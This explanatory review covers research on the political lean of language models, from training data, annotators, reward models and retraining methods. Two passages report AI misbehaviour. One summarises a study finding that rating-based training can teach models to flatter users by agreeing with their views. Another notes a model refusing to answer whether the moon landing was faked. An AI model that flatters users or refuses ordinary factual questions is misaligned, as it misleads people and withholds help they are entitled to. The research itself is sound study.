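### What the OLMo audit found

These are the results for OLMo 2. The last column comes from the document counts.

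| Training data | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training set | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Later, more filtered pre-training set | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

As in OLMo 3, the post-training data contains less political text, but that text is more one-sided. The most extreme ratio is the least certain because it is based on only 242 right-leaning documents.

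OLMo 3's main pre-training set had 1.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, down from 2.8 in OLMo 2. The overall patterns in the two generations were still very similar. Too much else changed between the versions for this to count as a test of rebalancing, but it suggests that a moderate change in the ratio need not have an obvious effect.

The topics differed too. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, Christianity, gun laws and the legal side of abortion. Even if a developer equalised the left and right totals, the text on each of these subjects could still lean to one side.

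Across the models and datasets, stances in the training text and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was about 0.92 before post-training and 0.96 after training on example answers. Ceron and colleagues infer that pre-training already establishes the match. Pythia, which often gave unusable answers, had a correlation of 0.66, which could have arisen by chance.

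Although high, the correlation of 0.9 is compatible with several explanations. It rests on eight points, one per policy issue. It also reflects only how slant varies across issues, regardless of its size, so a model with exactly half the slant of its data on every issue would still have a correlation of 1. And the pre-training collections resemble each other more than the models resemble them, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the collections' stances, so OLMo's answers would probably have matched Falcon's training data nearly as well as they matched OLMo's own.

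Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, ran into the same difficulty with a different method. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, used keywords to retrieve documents about each from five training collections, and had a language model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. Two versions of OLMo correlated with their own training data at 0.57 and 0.63. But most of the eight models studied also correlated with collections that their developers may never have used. The models may share the general slant of English text on the web, in which case swapping one large collection for another would change little.

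Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data, but Ceron and colleagues found their strongest match there. The two studies differ enough in their methods and samples of issues that neither result refutes the other.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), an audit of a widely used web collection called C4, suggests that the slant depends on the topic. Across 15 sensitive topics, it reports a strong progressive lean on social and cultural ones, such as abortion and gender equality, but a fairly even spread on economic ones. A developer who wanted to rebalance C4 would have to do it topic by topic.

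### Experiments that change the data

The direct test would be to train the same model twice from scratch, once on the usual text and once on a politically rebalanced version, and compare the answers. Waight and colleagues considered training many models on different mixes of text but judged it too expensive. Researchers have instead continued pre-training finished models on chosen text.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that predate ChatGPT, on six text collections of similar size. Three came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets, and three from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. The researchers removed hateful posts so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing, then retested the models on the Political Compass Test.

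Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. Training on left-wing Reddit forums produced the largest change, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 on the authoritarian side to 3.03 on the libertarian side. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, and news text moved them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

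*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that further training moves a model's scores whatever the political content of the text, so a shift alone is weak evidence that the text's politics caused it. Feng and colleagues have better evidence, because the direction of the shifts they found generally matched the politics of the text. Most of those shifts were small, however, which makes it less likely that a modest amount of opposing text would correct a finished model.

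Feng and colleagues also trained the altered RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech barely changed, but the errors were distributed differently across target groups. The model trained on left-wing Reddit scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, while the one trained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. Models were stricter about misinformation from outlets on the opposite political side. Accuracy at detecting misinformation fell from 88.8 per cent for the original model to 87.8 after training on left-wing Reddit and 86.0 after training on right-wing Reddit.

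These results complicate the case for deleting partisan text, because such text seems to help a model detect the other side's errors. Combining the predictions of the differently slanted models raised accuracy in detecting misinformation to 90.9 per cent, higher than any single model achieved. The researchers warn that filtering political text risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

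The best recent experiment concerns support for a government rather than left-right lean. Waight and colleagues continued pre-training Meta's Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then gave every version ordinary post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China.

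After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also raised the share of favourable answers, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no. The comparison with matched articles is valuable because it shows that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The effect also survived post-training, as it must if auditing the training data is to reduce lean in deployed models.

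Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so adding a few thousand articles could have a large effect. Adding as many English articles about abortion or taxation would have less effect, because a model has already been trained on vast numbers of them. Waight and colleagues expect influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country.

A newer design controls the subject matter more tightly. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses 52,304 topics that have an article in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. The researchers train copies of a model on one set of articles or the other, then test them in the same political conversations. Because the topics are identical, any difference between the copies should come from how the two encyclopedias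 treat them. But the experiment measures how receptive a model is to users of different politics, which may not correspond to the lean of its default answers.

All of these experiments add slanted text. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* reports a rare experiment that removes text. The researchers found that a Polish model for rating the emotional tone of text rated politicians' names differently by party. They deleted every training text that mentioned the politicians in their test and retrained the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rating gap between the ruling party's politicians and those of the largest opposition group fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. Party and gender together explained 66 per cent of the variation in ratings of political sentences before the deletion and 10 per cent afterwards.

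Some bias remained in the ratings of bare names, possibly because the deletion removed mentions of the party leader Jarosław Kaczyński but left those of his twin brother Lech, a former president from the same party. The test covered only 22 politicians, and a model that rates tone is much simpler than a chatbot. The remedy would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because one trained without any text about a country's leading politicians would be of little use for political questions.

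None of these studies balanced left-wing and right-wing text in a full pre-training collection and then measured a chatbot's answers. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of modifying training data to future work.

### What a balanced dataset would balance

In the sample of OLMo 2's main pre-training set, a developer could equalise the number of documents labelled left-leaning and right-leaning by deleting 8,146 of the 12,790 labelled left-leaning, which is under 3 per cent of the sample. But if the classifier finds 81 per cent of left-leaning documents and 89 per cent of right-leaning ones, as it did on OLMo's training text, and produces no false positives, about three left-leaning documents would still remain for every two right-leaning ones.

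A filter must also classify every document, whereas an audit can use a sample. At the speed Ceron and colleagues reported, one processor would take about 27 years to classify a billion documents. Companies have many processors, but they would probably want a smaller and faster classifier, and the small ones the researchers tried were considerably less accurate. The larger classifiers are themselves language models and likely have their own lean. For example, a model that classifies mildly progressive text as neutral would not remove it.

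Even with better classifiers, developers would have to decide what balance of views the training data should have. One of the court cases that Xu and colleagues used was about whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a survey, 53.6 per cent of respondents sided with the court against the bans (77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats). Developers could aim for equal numbers of documents for and against the bans, or they could match public opinion, which would mean slightly more against. That ratio would have to change whenever opinion did, and it would depend on whose opinion counts, since people in many countries use the same models.

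Equal shares are easy to check, but they assume that both sides of every dispute deserve the same space. Ceron and colleagues object that giving all opinions an equal chance could mean giving one to apologies for Nazism. Matching the shares to public opinion avoids that problem in most countries, but the public can be wrong about facts. A dataset that mirrored a survey on the human causes of climate change would include false claims in proportion to their popularity.

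The third option is to weight sources by reliability. Developers already do something like this with quality filters, programs that keep pages resembling text the developer considers good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that many filters treat Wikipedia, books and news articles as the standard for quality, which is a value judgment about whose writing to keep. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. But the filters don't seem to have a consistent effect on the left–right ratio. In OLMo 2, the more heavily filtered set was slightly further left than the main set, and in OLMo 3 it was slightly closer to even.

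Reliability is probably the best standard for questions of fact. It gives little guidance on questions of value, because a careful newspaper and a careful church can disagree about the death penalty without either being unreliable.

In some languages, no standard is easy to apply. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles from existing pre-training collections and finds that state media supply 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. Removing state media as unreliable would discard a large part of the little text available, and a developer who wanted equal shares might not find enough independent or opposition writing to balance it.

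### Audits of deployed models

Outsiders can't do this kind of audit on most of the chatbots people use. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't disclose even the size of the training collections for GPT-4 and Claude. Their study could include GPT-4o only by comparing its answers with public collections that it may not have been trained on.

Outsiders can still find traces of training data in a model's output. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave commercial models the first ten words, and checked whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Since the state media phrases were also harder to guess, the models had probably seen them in training. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models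 complete such phrases substantially more often. This method can show that the training data contains a kind of text, but not how much of it there is or how far it changes the model's answers, so it is a poor guide to what a developer should remove.

No data audit is known to have led to a measured reduction in a deployed chatbot's lean. The detailed audits cover open models, and none involved retraining the model on a corrected mix of data. Companies may rebalance political text privately, but outsiders can't tell whether this works without a published before-and-after comparison. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish datasheets listing their sources, filters and known biases, and want legislators to require independent audits. Either measure would let outsiders see a change in the data mix, but not whether the change had reduced the model's lean.

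## Changing who rates the answers

A developer can train a reward model on a few hundred thousand comparisons between answers, so recruiting annotators with more varied politics would probably cost far less than rebalancing the billions of documents used in pre-training.

### How ratings become scores

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts how often annotators will prefer answer A to answer B from the gap between the reward model's two scores, rA and rB:

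P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

During training, each choice of A raises the gap and each choice of B lowers it, by more when the model had predicted the opposite choice. With enough comparisons, these changes cancel out once the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose A. The formula doesn't account for who the annotators were, so the score blends the preferences of everyone in the pool.

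In an invented example, left-leaning raters prefer answer A 80 per cent of the time and right-leaning raters prefer it 30 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the raters lean left and 30 per cent lean right, the pool prefers A

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

or 65 per cent of the time. The score gap is then ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. An even pool prefers A 55 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.20. Balancing the pool removes about two-thirds of the gap but not all of it, because the left-leaning raters agree with each other more than the right-leaning ones do. The gap reaches zero only when left-leaning raters make up 40 per cent of the pool.

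The effect on the chatbot also depends on its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard result for training that penalises a model for straying from its earlier behaviour. For two answers, it implies

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(β × (rA − rB))

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table continues the invented example with β set to 3. Its last two columns show how often the trained chatbot gives answer A rather than B.

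| Left-leaning / right-leaning raters | Ratings that favour A | Score gap | Chatbot gives A, having started at 50% | Chatbot gives A, having started at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 65% | 0.62 | 86% | 95% |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | 0.20 | 65% | 85% |
| 40 / 60 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 30 / 70 | 45% | −0.20 | 35% | 62% |

If a model already leans left before anyone rates its answers, ratings that favour neither side will preserve that lean. Removing it would take ratings that favour the right.

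Changing the mix of raters has no effect if both groups prefer A equally often. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters each choose A 65 per cent of the time, every mix of the two gives the same gap of 0.62. This could happen if both groups prefer the clearer answer.

### Opinions before and after human feedback

An early comparison gave some support to the idea that annotators cause the lean. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of 60 American demographic groups.

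Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and it takes account of how far apart two answers are. If a model always chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale and everyone in a group chose the next option, "a fair amount", the score would be 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. These are some of the results, averaged over all the questions:

| Group | OpenAI's davinci (base model) | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (after feedback) | AI21's j1-grande (base model) | AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta (after feedback) |
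|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's base model matched conservatives and liberals almost equally well, while its later model was closer to liberals. The later model also best matched people earning over $100,000, whereas the base model had best matched those earning under $30,000. AI21's model shifted much less, although its earlier version may already have had some post-training.

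OpenAI's later models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled the annotators described in an OpenAI research paper, who were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian. Almost none of those annotators were 65 or older, and people of that age were among the groups that all the models matched poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. Age and education are also only a rough guide to someone's politics.

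The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because human feedback can also include example answers for the model to imitate. Text-davinci-003 also differed from liberal opinion in some ways. It matched the views of every political group less closely than the base model did, partly because it usually gave one option a probability above 99 per cent. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, while liberals were more divided. On religion, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

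### Reward models trained on facts

Annotators' politics can't be the whole cause of the lean, because most of the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only to recognise true statements, without any ratings of political answers, also leaned left. The researchers used four collections:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from models
- FEVER, a set of claims about people, places and things in Wikipedia
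- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 simple true and false statements that the researchers had generated with other language models

The researchers removed the political content they found in these collections, which was about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the others. The removed material included 35 SciQ questions about climate change. The researchers then trained three sizes of Pythia on each collection, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

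Annotators' politics could still contribute to the lean. The topic-by-topic results imply that the fact-trained models favoured the right-leaning side on the death penalty, while the three reward models trained on preferences favoured the left. People's preferences may account for some of that difference, but the two sets also had different base models.

Style is one of several other possible sources of the lean. For instance, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, a model might learn to mark down negations. The researchers checked this with a simple model that learns only from short word sequences. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the 4,000 generated statements but not on the other three collections, so style explains little of the overall result.

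*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, a Communications of the ACM news article about the research, raises two more possibilities. Even carefully chosen collections of facts may not be completely objective, or the base model may already associate truth with certain political positions, and training on facts may strengthen that association.

Christian and colleagues provide some evidence that a base model's associations can persist in a reward model, which usually begins as a copy of a language model. Earlier research had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same ratings, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest.

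The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, again with identical ratings and settings. They measured how highly each model scored words about individual achievement and words about relationships. The difference between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Training on around 100,000 comparisons made the difference small, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons.

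This study shows that two developers could hire the same annotators and still end up with different reward models. It didn't measure left–right lean, and its results don't point clearly to the left or right. The Llama models gave higher scores to words about fairness and authority, and the Gemma models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity, so each combined values that liberals tend to emphasise with values that matter more to conservatives.

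Elle's comparison of seven reward models with survey answers fits this explanation. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked political parties' supporters in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.83. That points to a shared cause, perhaps similar pre-training text or annotators. Elle also prompted the reward models to adopt a particular group's perspective, but this was not enough to overcome their biases.

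### Wider pools of raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects they chose themselves, often controversial ones, and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The dataset links every rating to a profile of the rater that covers age, gender, education, ethnicity and religion, among other things, but the listed questions don't include political affiliation.

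The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One of Google's models fell four places when the researchers counted only participants in the United States, and a small Llama model fell seven places among those in Asia. People also disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

The researchers simulated panels that each picked one model for the American sample, to see what happens when a narrow group decides for everyone. All-white panels chose models that suited non-white participants less well than those chosen by representative panels. No model was the favourite in more than 45 per cent of the conversations in which it appeared, so although a wider pool of raters can produce a fairer compromise, many people will still prefer a different answer.

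PRISM also suggests that ratings can discourage neutral behaviour whatever the raters' politics. Participants gave lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to refusals. These and other features of style explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores, so the effect was modest.

Participants also rated answers to prompts they had written themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training on human ratings, suggests that this arrangement may encourage flattery. If raters like answers that agree with them, left-leaning and right-leaning raters will each reward answers to their own prompts that match their views. The reward model can then learn to favor agreement even when the pool of raters covers both sides of an issue, so recruiting more conservatives would not correct the problem.

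PRISM recorded disagreement but did not train a model on the ratings or measure lean. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained models and measured lean, but they asked the public for rules instead of ratings. The project, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers by following a written set of principles called a constitution. Principles from the public replaced Anthropic's own.

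The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each proposal as

consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

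A proposal had to score above about 0.72 to be kept. One with 95 per cent support in one group and 40 per cent in the other would score 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40) and be dropped. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one between OpenAI's models. They tested both of their models for social bias and political ideology separately.

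They measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. One question, which Elle reproduces, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

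The researchers measured political ideology with survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. Using the public constitution instead of Anthropic's made no measurable difference to which political groups the model matched best. It lowered the model's match with every group, from very conservative to very liberal, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The model with the public constitution was more forthcoming on some questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

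Reduced social bias is therefore not evidence of reduced political lean. The lack of a political effect is also unsurprising, because the selection rule removed proposals that divided the two groups of voters. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings, so the experiment can't show what effect a different pool of annotators would have had.

### When the answers are too alike

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta researchers Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that those answers are often too similar for a diverse pool of annotators to make much difference. They give the example of a user who mentions struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, annotators will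 rarely be able to choose it.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that were either religious and traditional or secular, and that favoured either security or self-expression. These differences correlate with common political divides. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but almost all of the 21 leading models tested, answering in English, gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one.

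The researchers then tried to train models towards each kind of value. To keep the choices consistent, they had another model always pick the answer closer to the target value. Training on ordinary sets of answers barely worked, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent. After training on these sets, the models gave answers that fitted the target value better than the original models' answers in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

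Meta used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which lets researchers measure disagreement directly. Part of the dataset is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics. Zhang and colleagues show that models can learn more varied preferences when annotators compare more varied answers. They don't report whether a chatbot trained on Community Alignment leans less.

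Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Value Drifts* by repeatedly asking Llama and Qwen models 550 questions, on subjects such as immigration and abortion, during post-training. Most of the change in the models' answers came early, while they were learning from example answers. One set of examples raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in a small Llama model. Another set barely changed that share but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

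Further training on a popular set of comparisons usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. Bhatia and colleagues describe these effects as minimal, which seems an understatement for climate change, where the share of supportive answers rose by 1, 20 or 27 points, depending on the training method. When the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly opposed values, training on them could change the models' stances substantially. Annotators' politics should therefore matter more if the developer gives them politically different answers to compare.

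### Separate training on liberal and conservative ratings

The most direct way to test annotators' influence is to train one copy of a model on liberals' ratings and another on conservatives'. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They all rated answers from the same collection on gender-related subjects. Conservatives rated the answers as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

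The researchers took equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives and repeated the training on seven models. The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The two groups of copies did not differ in toxicity. So annotators' politics can affect a model's behaviour through their ratings, at least for the quality being rated. The researchers did not measure whether either group of copies favoured the left or the right on political questions.

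Agreement within each political group was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33 when rating toxicity. A handful of conservative raters would therefore be a poor substitute for a large sample.

How a developer combines ratings also matters. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more by keeping every rating than by keeping only the majority rating for each answer. They didn't test the effect on lean, but the invented example shows how majority voting might increase it. If three raters from the even pool judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 57 per cent of the time instead of 55, and the score gap grows from 0.20 to 0.30. With the 70/30 pool, the gap grows from 0.62 to 0.94. Majority voting can therefore undo part of the benefit of a more balanced pool.

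Two newer studies use related designs. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) is about flattery. It builds separate Democratic and Republican training sets from Pew survey answers rather than ratings of a chatbot's replies, and leaves out people who lean towards neither party. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores political lean from −3 for liberal to +3 for conservative, but it changes how much weight a reward model gives to different qualities, not who rates the answers.

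No published study appears to have varied annotators' politics and then measured the left–right lean of the trained chatbot. Such a study need not be expensive. Ali and colleagues used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and each participant rated only five answers. A similar experiment on lean would need political questions and answers that differ politically. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each political group's ratings, then compare how both copies and the original model respond to the same open-ended writing tasks, such as those in *IssueBench*.

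## Retraining, steering and prompting experiments

Developers can also train a finished chatbot further on chosen examples, alter its internal signals while it generates text, or give it different instructions. These methods don't require new pre-training text or new annotators. They are cheap enough for small research teams, which usually measure lean before and after.

Nearly all of these experiments changed a model's score. A remedy also has to move the model towards the centre, which is harder than moving it left or right, and it has to work beyond the original test without making the answers worse.

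### Rozado's three retrained models

In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models, ten times each, around the start of 2024. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis, where negative scores are left-wing, and −4.2 on the social axis, where negative scores are libertarian. They also scored left of centre on nearly all the other questionnaires. The exception was the Nolan Test, on which most came out as moderates.

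Five base models scored close to the centre, but their scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random answers, so they are weak evidence that post-training causes the lean. On average, 42 per cent of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11 per cent for the conversational models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the permitted answers, then checked a sample by hand. The manual and automated classifications agreed 93 per cent of the time for conversational models but only 56 per cent for base models.

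Rozado therefore treats the base-model result as inconclusive. A base model may already have absorbed a lean from its training text that becomes visible only when post-training teaches it to answer questions coherently. That could happen even if the post-training were politically neutral.

Rozado then used OpenAI's public retraining service to make three versions of GPT-3.5, training each on published writing and on GPT-3.5's answers to political questions, written in the intended style.

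| Model | Published sources | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftwingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, and writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightwingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, and writers such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

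LeftwingGPT moved left on the questionnaires, RightwingGPT moved right, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. This seems to conflict with *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, which found that the political content of the training text made no distinct difference to the scores. The results may differ because Rozado's models were trained to answer political questions, a task close to filling in the questionnaires. The factor analysis also didn't examine training settings, so stronger or longer training might have produced a political effect.

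Some evidence suggests that the partisan shifts carried over to other tests. When Rozado included LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT in the 2025 study with four measures, both leaned the intended way in their policy recommendations and their comments on public figures. But LeftwingGPT used many more of the Democrats' characteristic phrases, while RightwingGPT favoured the Republicans' phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that Republican phrases may be less common in everyday language.

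DepolarizingGPT, the only one of the three that resembles a remedy, was not in that comparison. Rozado believes it scored near the centre because it gave consistently moderate answers, whereas the base models' left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out. A user who wanted to hear both sides might still be dissatisfied with a model that always recommends the moderate position. The 2024 study didn't test whether any of the three models had become less accurate.

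### Training on partisan preferences

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, retrained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to lean left or right. They built the training data in three steps with a larger model, Llama 3 70B:

1. They collected posts from Truth Social, a network with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. The larger model discarded posts that were of low quality or didn't fit the intended ideology.
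2. For each remaining post, the larger model wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer.
3. It then wrote two new answers to that instruction, one supporting the intended ideology and one opposing it.

One instruction in the right-leaning set is to analyze President Biden's policies. The preferred answer describes "devastating consequences" for Americans, and the rejected one describes benefits. The final right-leaning set contained 2,800 such pairs, and the left-leaning set contained 2,300.

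The researchers trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's current probabilities of writing the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are those probabilities before training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *PoliTune* set β to 0.1. At that setting, doubling p₁ and halving p₂ raises σ only from 0.50 to 0.53, so training continues to increase p₁ relative to p₂.

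To measure the result, the researchers asked each model about its ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 for strongly left-leaning to 20 for strongly right-leaning, with 10 as neutral. After training on right-leaning data, the Llama model's scores were close to 20, while training on left-leaning data lowered them. Its Political Compass scores moved in the same directions. The researchers needed only one graphics processor because they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged.

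Training on plain text moved the models less efficiently than training on text arranged as instructions and answers. When the researchers used the original posts as answers, the model picked up the posts' style. Asked about inflation and unemployment, it replied, "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The model trained on paired answers wrote full, structured arguments.

*PoliTune* did not test accuracy, and better prose does not guarantee it. One of its training pairs asks how the writer checks the credibility of sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relies on institutions "that share my values" and on outlets such as Breitbart, while the rejected answer cross-checks several outlets and fact-checking sites. A model trained on many pairs like this could learn to choose its evidence based on party.

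Agiza and colleagues did not try to move a model to the political centre, and their method has no obvious target for doing so, because each training pair needs a preferred side.

### Training for balance

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model more balanced. They were concerned with chatbots that state no opinion but treat comparable subjects differently. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements.

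Their test contains 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Models are asked to describe each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, with each request worded five ways, which gives 1,000 matched pairs of requests. A language model acting as judge scores each pair for how evenly the tested model treats the two subjects, checking for 38 techniques such as loaded words and selective caveats. It also scores each answer for helpfulness. A model that hedges about everything can score well on balance but not on helpfulness, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks can be helpful but unbalanced.

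The researchers retrained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and rewarded a direct and substantial answer. The other half were open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. It then judged where Qwen's answer fell between them. The reward was

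reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer midway between the two slants earned 4 points for balance, a mildly slanted one 2, and a strongly slanted one 1. A substantial answer earned 3 points for helpfulness, an evasive one 1, and a broken one 0. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced, substantial answer earned 12, a mildly slanted, substantial one 6, and a balanced but evasive one 4.

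| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between paired subjects | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on the same requests | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's public test | 82% | 98% |
| Policy preferences (negative is left) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

The first two gains are large, and they don't seem to depend on a single judge or wording. GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training, judged the answers in the table. With DeepSeek's V4 Pro as judge, balance rose less, but still considerably, from 20.6 to 45.2 per cent. The training requests began with "Tell me", but the model's balance score for requests to "argue" a position also rose, from 20 to 61 per cent.

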